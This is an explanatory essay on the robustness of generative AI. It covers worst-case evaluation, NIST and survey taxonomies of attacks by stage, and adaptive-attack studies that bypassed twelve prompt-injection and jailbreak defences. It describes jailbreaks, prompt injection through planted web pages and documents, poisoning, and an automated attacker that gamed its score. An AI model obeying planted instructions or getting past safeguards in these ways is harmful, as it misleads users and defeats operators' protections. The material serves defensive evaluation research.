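# Robustness and Trustworthiness of Generative AI Across Training, Inference and Deployment

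## What do robustness and trustworthiness mean for a generative model?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, audio, video or code after training on a large set of examples. A classifier, by contrast, only picks from a fixed list of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators all run on generative models, and there are people who want to make each of them misbehave. Robustness is how well a system keeps its intended behaviour when inputs vary or when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Trustworthiness includes robustness as well as safety, privacy, fairness, truthfulness and accountability.

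A language model works on short pieces of text called tokens. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the internet, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones, so developers train it further. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example. People wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate. Other people compared alternative answers, and a second model learned to predict which ones they would prefer. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to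 give answers that the second model scored highly. When the finished model is in use, software feeds it a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Most image generators of the past few years are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to a captioned picture, in amounts ranging from a faint grain to enough to make the picture unrecognisable, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and removes it over a number of steps. At each step, the network estimates how much noise to remove, guided by the user's text.

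Vassilev and colleagues also sketch a small financial assistant to show where each stage occurs. A user asks for the net income of a company called ACME in the first quarter of 2020, and then for its operating cash flow. The software looks up ACME's published results and passes them to a language model along with the question.

The training stage covers everything that sets the model's weights, including data collection, pretraining and fine-tuning, even when the financial firm does the fine-tuning itself. At the inference stage, the finished model receives an input and produces an output. Here the input is one long text containing the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the retrieved documents and the new question. The deployment stage covers the running service around the model, including its database, filters, access rules, logs and updates. Vassilev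 and colleagues count two stages and put inference-time attacks under deployment. Keeping inference separate is useful in practice because one company often trains the model while another builds the service, and each can repair only its own part.

### Worst case and average case

The formal idea of robustness is cleanest for a classifier. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the model and $\ell$ a loss, a number that is high when the answer is wrong. An ordinary accuracy test estimates the average loss over inputs as they normally turn up:

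$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

Robustness against an attacker swaps each input for the worst version of it that the attacker is allowed to submit:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\right]$$

The set $A(x)$ contains the permitted alterations. In much of the research on image classifiers, no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A cat still looks like a cat after such a small change, so the correct label stays the same and any other label is an error.

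The two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse a request that can be worded in 1,000 ways, and the model refuses 999 of them. Someone who picks a wording at random succeeds 0.1% of the time, while someone who can search through all the wordings always succeeds.

A test with ordinary variation measures something close to the average. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test as part of TrustGen, a benchmark for language, image-generating and image-reading models. The test added misspellings, emoji, hashtags, fragments of another language, irrelevant remarks and obscure words to 400 questions with known answers and 400 open-ended ones. On the questions with known answers, a language model's robustness score was the share of cases in which its answer stayed the same. Scores ranged from about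 89% to 99%, though they are now out of date because all the models date from 2024 or earlier. A high score gives no information about $R_{\text{worst}}$, because the changes were not chosen to make the model fail.

For deliberate attacks, the basic measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack achieves its goal. The two shares can differ widely. If an attack works on 1% of independent tries and testers make 100 tries per test case, it will work at least once in about 63% of test cases, so they could accurately report either 1% or 63%. The rate also covers only the attacks that testers tried. It can show that the worst case is at least this bad, but a low rate does not rule out a more effective attack, so testers need to adapt their attacks to the defence.

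### Why open-ended output makes this harder

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that every part of the worst-case definition becomes harder to specify when the model writes free text.

The loss is harder to define for a generative model than for an image classifier, whose errors can be checked against labels. There is no such label for a "harmful" answer, and non-experts have trouble judging whether dangerous instructions would actually work. Researchers therefore often use another language model as a judge. Rando and colleagues note that many of these judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the reply is useless. A defence could also use the same judge as its own filter, which would automatically give it a perfect score. The loss also has to account for usefulness, because a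 model that refuses every request is safe but has no use.

The set of allowed attacks is also hard to define. The pixel limit made sense because the correct answer depended on the input, so turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog would not count as an attack. With generative models, developers want certain outputs never to appear, whatever the input. There is therefore no natural limit, and researchers almost always allow any text. Judging a model by its worst response to any text is a very strict test. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Yet some inputs hardly count as attacks, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence that the user has just typed, which reveals no new weakness.

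Once the loss and the set are defined, someone still has to find the maximum loss over that set. For images, an attacker can compute which way to nudge each pixel. This method works badly on text, which comes in discrete pieces, and in 2025 Rando and colleagues judged that people writing attacks by hand still beat automated search. If they were right, a failed automated attack was weak evidence of safety.

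Rando and colleagues themselves raise a reasonable objection to this argument, that a language model seems to have a simpler job than a classifier. A classifier has to keep recognising guacamole while never labelling a cat as guacamole, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. They answer that a forbidden request can be broken into innocent-looking questions, so it is hard to specify what the model must never produce. That seems right for knowledge that can be split into pieces, but it is less convincing where one recognisable output is the whole harm, such as an image of a particular kind. They also accept that newer models were generally harder to attack than older ones, but attribute this to progress on the average case, with the worst case barely improved.

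TrustGen had a milder form of the same problem. Huang and colleagues could not check for identical answers on the open-ended questions, so a judge model decided whether the replies before and after the change tied. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, scored about 93% on questions with known answers and 66% on open-ended ones. Part of that gap probably comes from the stricter measure, since two essays are less likely to tie than two labels are to match. Nine of the 19 models got no open-ended score because Huang and colleagues could not switch off the randomness in how those models pick tokens. Those models can give different replies to the same question even without a misspelling.

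### Robustness as one part of trustworthiness

In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's risk management framework, a trustworthy AI system has seven characteristics. It does its job accurately and consistently ("valid and reliable"), does not endanger people or property, and holds up against attacks and mishaps ("secure and resilient"). Somebody answers for it and is open about it, people can make sense of its workings and its outputs, it protects privacy, and those who run it keep harmful bias in check. (The framework is due to change. According to the notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House asked in July 2025 for the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which touches robustness.)

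TrustGen uses a similar list, but one designed for scoring models: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics and advanced AI risk. The guidelines by Huang and colleagues also include accountability and transparency, which the benchmark understandably omits, since prompting a model can't show whether a company takes responsibility for its mistakes.

The lists also differ in how they combine characteristics into an overall judgment. NIST treats trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics. Huang and colleagues average the scores, so a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another. The image generator SD-3.5-large scored 94 for robustness and 47 for safety, meaning it produced unsafe pictures for more than half of the unsafe descriptions it received, but its average was still 69. A developer also cannot simply raise every score at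 once. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems built for accuracy alone tend to do worse on fairness and resistance to attack, and that building for resistance can reduce accuracy and fairness.

Both terms are used loosely, especially robustness. NIST defines it as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" and places it under "valid and reliable", while data poisoning and deliberately misleading inputs fall under "secure and resilient". Two years later, Vassilev and colleagues, also writing for NIST, used robustness to mean the ability to withstand attacks and described it as worst-case performance. Huang and colleagues use both meanings in one paper. Under their robustness guideline, models should withstand jailbreaks, but they score robustness on misspellings and the like and count jailbreaks towards safety.

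The meaning of "safety" varies in the same way. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, records that participants had no single definition of the term. They observed that machine-learning researchers often equate safety with robustness to altered inputs, and that many methods for achieving it assume a narrow and artificial attacker. A claim that a model is "robust" or "safe" therefore needs to specify what the model is robust to or safe from.

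### What attackers want and what they can touch

A threat model supplies that second half by stating what an attacker wants, knows and can access. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims into four groups, and attacks of each kind could harm the financial assistant.

An attack on confidentiality (usually called privacy in this field) extracts something that should stay hidden, such as another client's documents, the system prompt, the training data or the weights. An attack on integrity makes the assistant serve the attacker's purpose, for instance by misreporting ACME's income. An attack on availability stops other people from using the service, for example by giving the model a long and pointless task. Misuse is an aim that arose with generative models, in which the attacker wants the model's full abilities without the developer's restrictions.

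Access varies just as much.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Who might have it in the financial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Read the model's internals, and often alter them | Anyone, if the firm built on an open-weight model, which is free to download |
| Output scores | Send queries and see the probabilities behind each answer | A developer using an interface that returns them |
| Outputs only | Send queries and read the answers | An ordinary customer |
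| Training data | Add or change examples before training | Someone who edits a web page that the model's developer later collects |
| Third-party content | Change material that the model reads while running | Someone who publishes a document that the assistant's database picks up |

Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the model, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. Testing against white-box attackers gets closest to the worst case, though such attackers may be rare in practice. Rando and colleagues point out that in older robustness research even the strongest attacker could read a model's weights but not change them, because anyone able to retrain a classifier can trivially make it inaccurate. Retraining now counts as a serious attack because someone who wants forbidden information from a language model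 does not mind damaging the model to get it. Retraining does not always require downloading the weights, since some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easy to confuse because their text can look similar, but they differ in who is harmed. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user gets what they wanted, and the harm falls on the developer or on anyone hurt by what the user does next. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in something the model will read, and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction. The victim is usually the user. For example, if a document in the assistant's database contains hidden instructions to play down ACME's losses, the customer who asks about them gets a false answer and may never find out.

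Usage is not settled here either. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "indirect prompt injection" for injection by a third party and use "direct prompt injection" for attacks on the operator, in which a user's instructions override the operator's, for example to extract the system prompt.

The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections affects both defence and measurement. An operator can ban a customer who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but banning a customer whose document search turned up a planted instruction punishes someone who did not write it. Testers need judgement to decide whether a jailbroken answer is harmful, while an injection often aims to trigger a concrete act, such as sending an email, and they can check whether the email was sent.

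## How did security researchers come to sort attacks by stage?

Researchers sorted attacks by stage long before generative models existed, starting with spam filters in the 2000s. A simple spam filter gave each word a weight $w_i$, counted how often the word occurred in a message ($x_i$), and blocked the message if the total was too high:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

A spammer could lower the score by changing $x$, for example by padding the message with words that rarely occur in spam and so have negative weights. A spammer could also change $w$, by sending mail that the filter's owner would later use as training examples. This second attack requires some influence over the training data, but it affects everybody's mail, whereas changing $x$ gets only one message through.

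Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) trace the early work in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 20-year survey that shares its main title with NIST's taxonomy. Dalvi and colleagues showed that slight edits could get spam past linear filters, and Lowd and Meek developed "good word" attacks, which query the filter. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues proposed a general framework that separated attacks on the learning process from attacks on a trained model. Researchers now usually call the first kind poisoning and the second evasion. The first poisoning attacks, also from 2006, targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms.

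Researchers then focused mostly on evasion. In 2013 two groups independently found that an attacker who can read a neural network's weights can calculate which small changes to an input will make the network misclassify it. The altered images, called adversarial examples, looked unchanged to people. Later researchers found stronger attacks, printed them as patches that work on physical objects, and extended them to speech, text and video. The topic became so popular that several recent surveys date the whole field from 2014, as Tekeste and colleagues complain.

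Researchers kept the two-stage split through all of this, although one attack, the backdoor, doesn't fit it neatly. The attacker plants a trigger during training and has to present it again once the model is in use, so they need to control both $w$ and $x$.

### Three versions of the NIST taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy went through three versions in two years, and most of the changes concern generative AI. Alina Oprea and Apostol Vassilev wrote the March 2023 draft, which sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They defined generative models and described attacks that extract memorised training text from language models such as GPT-2, but they gave chatbots and prompt injection only about a page at the end, under the heading "Beyond Models and Data". They thought the possible harms went further than those their taxonomy covered, and they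 advised against using chatbots wherever people need to trust the information.

Ten months later, in the January 2024 report, Vassilev and colleagues added a fifth dimension, the type of system, and gave predictive and generative AI separate taxonomies. They had two main reasons for the split. First, one organisation used to collect the data, train the model and run it, whereas now a developer often adapts somebody else's pretrained model. Second, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A spam filter only has to score its input $x$, but a chatbot has to separate the instructions in $x$ from the other material.

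The 2024 report also added a fourth attacker goal, "abuse", which meant repurposing a system for the attacker's own ends, such as producing hate speech. The March 2025 edition renamed the goal "misuse enablement" and narrowed it to cases where the attacker gets around a technical restriction imposed by the system's owner. Someone who writes propaganda with an unrestricted model would fit the 2024 wording but not the 2025 one. The change makes sense for a security taxonomy, since that person hasn't bypassed any protection.

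The other revisions were smaller. The 2024 version treated a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompt injection, while the 2025 version groups both under a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks". In the list of attacker capabilities for generative AI, the 2025 version replaces control of the source code with control of the model, which covers people who retrain an open-weight model or use a company's fine-tuning service. It also adds a short section on agents (software that repeatedly prompts a model and carries out the actions the model chooses), in which Vassilev and colleagues describe research on agent security as still at an early stage.

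The taxonomy's five dimensions in 2025 are the type of system, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues treat the classification as independent of modality, or the kind of data, and only list the modalities that researchers have attacked. (The 2023 draft mentioned audio under text, while the 2025 edition lists audio and video separately.) A poisoned image and a poisoned paragraph can therefore belong to the same category, though the same safeguard may not work on both.

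### Directions, smaller stages and model types

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by the direction in which they run between data and models:

- **Data to data:** the attacker strips a watermark from a picture, or decrypts protected data without the key.
- **Data to model:** the attacker poisons the training data, fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, or jailbreaks it.
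- **Model to data:** the attacker recovers training examples from a model, or finds out whether a particular record was among them.
- **Model to model:** the attacker copies a model by querying it and training another one on the answers.

They argue that surveys usually treat these attacks in isolation, although one attack can make another easier. They classify attacks separately by timing and by the attacker's goals. They keep the three traditional goals of privacy, integrity and availability, so they count a jailbreak as an attack on integrity, whereas NIST puts jailbreaks in a separate category.

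Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, also sort attacks by stage but use eight stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool and agent execution, and deployment and maintenance. They treat the stages as security boundaries as well as steps in time. Their main complaint is that the vocabulary is ambiguous. "Poisoning", for example, can refer to attacks on pretraining data, a document database, an agent's memory or monitoring logs, and each needs a different defence. They also describe seven kinds of attacker, and they checked their categories against practitioners' lists such as the one from OWASP, a software-security community.

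*Safety at Scale*, a 2025 survey by Xingjun Ma and colleagues, sorts attacks by model type rather than by stage, with separate parts for language models, image generators and agents, among others.

### One planted page in four schemes

Suppose a kettle manufacturer publishes a web page containing a paragraph meant to make AI systems recommend its kettles. In one case, a developer scrapes the page and trains a language model on it. If the attack works, the model favours those kettles months later for anyone who asks, even when the page isn't in the conversation. In the other case, a shopping agent opens the page while working for one customer, and its model treats the paragraph as an instruction, but its weights don't change. Deleting the paragraph protects agents that visit the page later, but it doesn't fix the model that was trained on it.

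| Scheme | Page scraped for training | Page read by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 edition | Data poisoning, at the training stage | Indirect prompt injection, at the deployment stage |
| Wang and Luan | Data to model, at training time | Data to model, at inference or deployment time |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Data collection, by an attacker who influences training data | Retrieval, prompting and tool use, by an attacker who controls outside content |
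| *Safety at Scale* | Language models | Agents |

In the NIST scheme, the cases differ on two of the five dimensions, stage and capability. In both, the system is generative, the goal is to corrupt the answer, and the manufacturer needs to know very little about the model. This seems a fair description of their similarities and differences.

The two stages fit some cases less well. Suppose the shopping service saves a copy of the page in its own document database. Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge base poisoning" but list it as a technique of indirect prompt injection. Classing it as a deployment attack is reasonable because the model's weights don't change. But the planted text survives the deletion of the original page, much as it would in a trained model. Sorting attacks into two stages also doesn't show that the database's owner has to remove the text and that the model's developer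 could do little about it.

Wang and Luan put the scraped page under data to model. The page read by the agent seems to belong there too, since outside text changes what the model does in both cases. But it fits only loosely, because their comparison of the four directions assumes that a data-to-model attacker can influence training or fine-tuning data. The manufacturer doesn't influence either when an agent only reads the page. Their list of ten representative attacks doesn't include prompt injection, and the nearest entry is the jailbreak, where the attacker is normally the user. If the planted text made the agent send the customer's emails to a stranger, the leak would fit poorly under model to data, which concerns training data. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on the timing axis to tell the cases apart.

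The eight-stage scheme captures the most here, because it has a different attacker for each case and a stage for the saved copy. It also links the cases to different defences. For the scraped page, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest tracking where data came from, removing duplicates and scanning for poison. For the page the agent reads, they suggest labelling outside content as untrusted and giving the agent only the permissions its task needs.

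The drawback is that an attack no longer belongs to a single stage. The planted text enters through retrieval, takes effect during prompting and does its damage through a tool. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang accept this and deliberately avoid treating attack names as mutually exclusive, but the overlap means that counting attacks per stage would be of little use. Their stages also suit only systems built around a language model, including multimodal systems where the language model is the central planner or interface. An image generator trained on poisoned pictures would therefore fall outside their scheme unless a language model ran it.

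Sorting by model type helps a team that builds one kind of product find the relevant research, but it hides that the manufacturer did the same thing in both cases. The categories can also overlap in one product, because the language model trained on the page may later run inside the shopping agent.

### "Inference" and "deployment"

Some of the differences between these schemes are only in wording. The 2025 edition puts attacks on a finished model under the heading "Deployment-time attacks" in its predictive half and "Inference-time attacks" in its generative half, though the paragraph under the second heading opens with the deployment stage. The March 2023 draft used "testing/deployment time". All three terms refer to the period after training. NIST calls that period deployment and uses "inference" for what the model does during it.

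Wang and Luan separate inference-time attacks from deployment-time attacks, but not very successfully. They define inference-time attacks as those that use crafted queries, and deployment-time attacks as those that target updates, configurations and the points where a model connects to other software. The distinction is sensible, but their examples of deployment-time attacks are copying a model through its query interface and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data), and both work by sending queries. Of the ten representative attacks in their table, five can happen at deployment time, and all five can also happen at inference time.

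Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish inference from deployment most clearly. They define inference as the moment a prompt reaches the model, while deployment and maintenance cover tasks such as monitoring, updates, access control and restoring earlier versions. They give retrieval and tools their own stages, so their meaning of deployment is narrower than the whole running service, which would include both.

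Surveys also differ on which stage membership inference belongs to. Vassilev and colleagues place it at deployment because the attacker sends the queries then. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang discuss it under pretraining because the model learns then from the record the attacker later tests for. Both choices are defensible, but "stage" means the time of the attack in one scheme and the origin of the weakness in the other. A reader comparing the two surveys could easily mistake this for a disagreement about how the attack works.

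### The stages in one research programme

Defenders also use "stage" to describe when someone can repair a weakness, which may differ from when an attack occurs. One example is a computer-science dissertation completed at the University of Texas at Arlington in summer 2026, whose aims are to find the weaknesses of generative models, develop defences for them, and design safeguards for models in use. Much of it concerns programs that summarise text.

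These programs often have a "lead bias", meaning that they favour whatever comes first in an article. The dissertation shows that an attacker can exploit this bias by making changes to the input that keep chosen information out of the summary. That is an attack at inference. The defence, however, changes the weights. Its name is Bias-Amplified Task Vector Negation, and task-vector negation in general works by training a copy of the model to show more of an unwanted behaviour, and then moving the original weights in the opposite direction:

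$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{biased}} - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_{\text{biased}}$ for the copy's weights, and $\lambda$ for the step size. The method reduced lead bias by 31% on average across 11 models and six datasets, which left most of the bias in place, and it preserved summary quality. It also made the models more robust, including against adaptive attacks that targeted other parts of the article.

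The dissertation also covers poisoning. Poisoned training examples changed how a summariser behaved and, as a side effect, made its summaries more extractive, meaning that they copied more of the source's wording. To repair such a model, the method estimates which training examples influenced the bad behaviour, filters those candidates by how the model behaves, and trains the model in reverse on those that remain so that it unlearns them. This recovered 85.3% of the intended behaviour without retraining from scratch. It requires access to the weights and the training data, so a company that only rents a model couldn't use it. The dissertation also offers a way for people outside the developer to detect poisoning from the model's responses alone, but not to repair it.

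For models in use, the dissertation proposes a checking system of several language-model agents. One analyses what the user is trying to do, another assesses safety, and a third decides. The system judges the request and the reply together, and it did better than a single agent on several safety datasets, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. Unlike the repair for lead bias, this safeguard acts when the attack arrives.

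Some programs automatically read companies' privacy policies and report on them. In an experiment similar to the planted web page, the dissertation examines what happens when a company rewords its policy to mislead such a program. The company is then the attacker, and the person relying on the analysis is the victim.

Changes too small to see made PLIP, a model that links pathology images with text, misclassify every image in the attack. But PLIP is probably not a generative model. It converts an image and a piece of text into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. To classify a tissue sample, it compares the image with several candidate descriptions and picks the closest. Oprea and Vassilev's March 2023 draft defined a generative model as one that learns the distribution of its training data and generates similar examples. PLIP generates neither images nor text, so it belongs with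 predictive AI, and the attack on it continues the line of adversarial examples that began in 2013. Some generative models use a similar component to read images, and the same weakness might affect the text they write. A misclassification rate can't show how often that would happen, because those models don't choose from a fixed set of descriptions.

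## How should a claim of robustness be tested?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say they think people who defend language models are repeating a mistake made with image classifiers by testing each defence only on a fixed list of older attacks. They recount that after 2013, researchers proposed many ways to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, and other researchers kept breaking them with variations on known attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images, and similar studies followed in 2018 and 2020.

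Such a list is only a small part of what an attacker may submit. In terms of the worst-case formula for robustness, the test replaces the full set of permitted inputs $A(x)$ with a short list $S(x)$ taken from it:

$$R_{\text{static}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\right] \le R_{\text{worst}}$$

A developer can reduce the left-hand side to zero by blocking everything on the list, without changing the right-hand side. Developers can do this without intending to cheat, because they often test a defence on much the same published attacks they used to design or train it.

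Researchers trained image classifiers on altered pictures computed in advance. The classifiers handled those pictures but failed on new altered ones. Training protected the classifiers only when the software kept computing new attacks against their current weights, and even then only against the kind of alteration used in training.

A claim of robustness should be tested with an adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defence and adjusts the attack to it. Cryptographers have worked this way since the 1880s, assuming that the enemy knows how the system is designed.

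### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences from four families. The defences add wording to the prompt, train the model further, put a separate filter around it, or rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know.

Their four kinds of attacker, three automated and one human, all work in a loop of proposing texts, scoring them and revising the best. The gradient attacker uses the model's weights to calculate which tokens to change. This calculation is unreliable for text, so they tried it on only one defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that writes a candidate, receives the reply and a score, and repeats this for five rounds. Training then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. The search attacker keeps a pool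 of candidates and has a language model rewrite the promising ones, using up to 800 queries.

| Family | Defence | Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | Search | 99% |
| Prompt wording | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% |
| Prompt wording | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Further training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
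| Further training | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Search | 95% |

The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. Secrecy gave MELON some protection, since the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with full information.

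With no defence added, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted AgentDojo's fixed attack every time, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. This may be the most telling result, because a developer who added a useless filter to that model and ran the standard test would have reported a perfect score.

The headline figure has exceptions. The filter results in the table are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on GPT-5 Mini the search beat PIGuard only 49% of the time and Spotlighting 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but they did not test this. PIGuard's better results also came with a drop in the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed, from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside content, because the attacks would have failed by design in most of the chosen tasks. The study therefore mostly covers defences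 that need a model to recognise or resist hostile text, and it doesn't show that every possible defence fails.

The human attackers competed in an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote planted instructions and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. They did not know whether a defence was in place, but they beat every challenge.

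On the 29 scenarios attempted by both people and the automated search, at least one person succeeded in each, whereas the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans because it counts a success by any of them against a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, to write its attacks, so automated attackers have probably improved since.

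### How much should the attacker be allowed to spend?

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. They wanted to know whether each defence works, and did not try to measure how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not secure in the way a good cipher is, because breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone has.

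Real attackers have limited budgets. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, rather than aim for perfect robustness. They measure the computation an attacker needs to make half of the harmful requests succeed. A gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation against a language model with 7 billion weights as against one from the same family with half a billion. A simple attack that tries ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much.

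The objection is sound in principle, but these figures should not reassure defenders much. An attacker will pick the method that works with the fewest resources, so the twentyfold increase hardly matters if templates are available. Against the larger model, the template attack needed about 23 trillion operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in about a second. The attacks in the twelve-defence study were not very resource-intensive either. When the search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence.

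Computation is only one of an attacker's constraints. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that attackers also pay for each query and that repeated suspicious queries may give them away. The search attacker also received each filter's confidence score, which an outsider often can't see. A developer can therefore reasonably claim that a defence makes attacks harder, provided they specify how much harder, for which attacker, and measured against the easiest attack anyone has found.

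### Adaptive tests in 2026

Later studies also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the gaps were smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences against prompt injection, first with fixed attacks and then with six adaptive ones. On the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the most effective attack on each defence, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

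The two averages are not quite comparable. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks, which take more resources to run, ran on 40 cases that He and colleagues call a "vulnerable subset". Choosing vulnerable cases would raise the adaptive average even if the adaptive attacks were no better. Given the earlier study, it is believable that adaptive attacks do better, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

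He and colleagues also propose a defence, which kept all six adaptive attacks below 10%. Adaptive attacks are a better test than a fixed list, but the team that built the defence also chose the attacks, so somebody else should now try to break it.

An adaptive attack can fail without showing that a defence is robust. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave as if planted instructions were absent, which cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried an attack program that learns from its score. For most combinations of model and defence, the score stayed at zero, so it didn't separate nearly successful attempts from hopeless ones and the program never improved. They write that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limit their claims to fixed attacks.

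A failed search for attacks may only mean that the search was bad. One way to check is to run the same search on the undefended model. If it fails there too, its failure against the defended model isn't evidence that the defence works. Automated scores can also overstate an attack's success. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker learned to repeat a string many times because the model would then echo it, which earned a high score without defeating the defence. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

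Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 21 scenarios in 2026. Language models acted as the attackers and could revise their attacks over 15 rounds. They succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time over all 15. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single one, so a test with one attacker can miss many. The averages also hide weak spots. Attacks on Opus succeeded less often overall than attacks on GPT-5.4 (8.3% against 11.1%), but on one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

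It is hard to say how much of the rise over 15 rounds came from adaptation. An attacker who learned nothing and had a 1% chance of success in each round would succeed at least once in 15 rounds about 14% of the time, which is within the reported range.

### Resistance after k attempts

A test therefore needs to state how many tries the attacker had. Resistance after $k$ attempts is the share of test cases in which the attacker has still not succeeded after $k$ tries. If case $i$ gives way with probability $p_i$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the expected resistance over $n$ cases is

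$$\text{Resistance}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k$$

The attack success rate after $k$ attempts is one minus this number. If every case has a 1% chance per try, it grows as follows:

| Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

In one case from the human contest, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, which was on a low reasoning setting and protected by Spotlighting, but contestants still beat the challenge.

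The same arithmetic limits what a clean test result can show. If testers make 100 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because an attack that succeeds 3% of the time will still fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, after $n$ failures in a row, testers can rule out only success rates above roughly $3/n$. To support a claim that fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds, they need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a success.

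Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023. With one answer per request, none of the requests counted as a success. With 100 answers per request, a judge model rated at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. Llama 2 is far behind current models, so the figure is of historical interest, but any model that picks its tokens at random could show the same effect.

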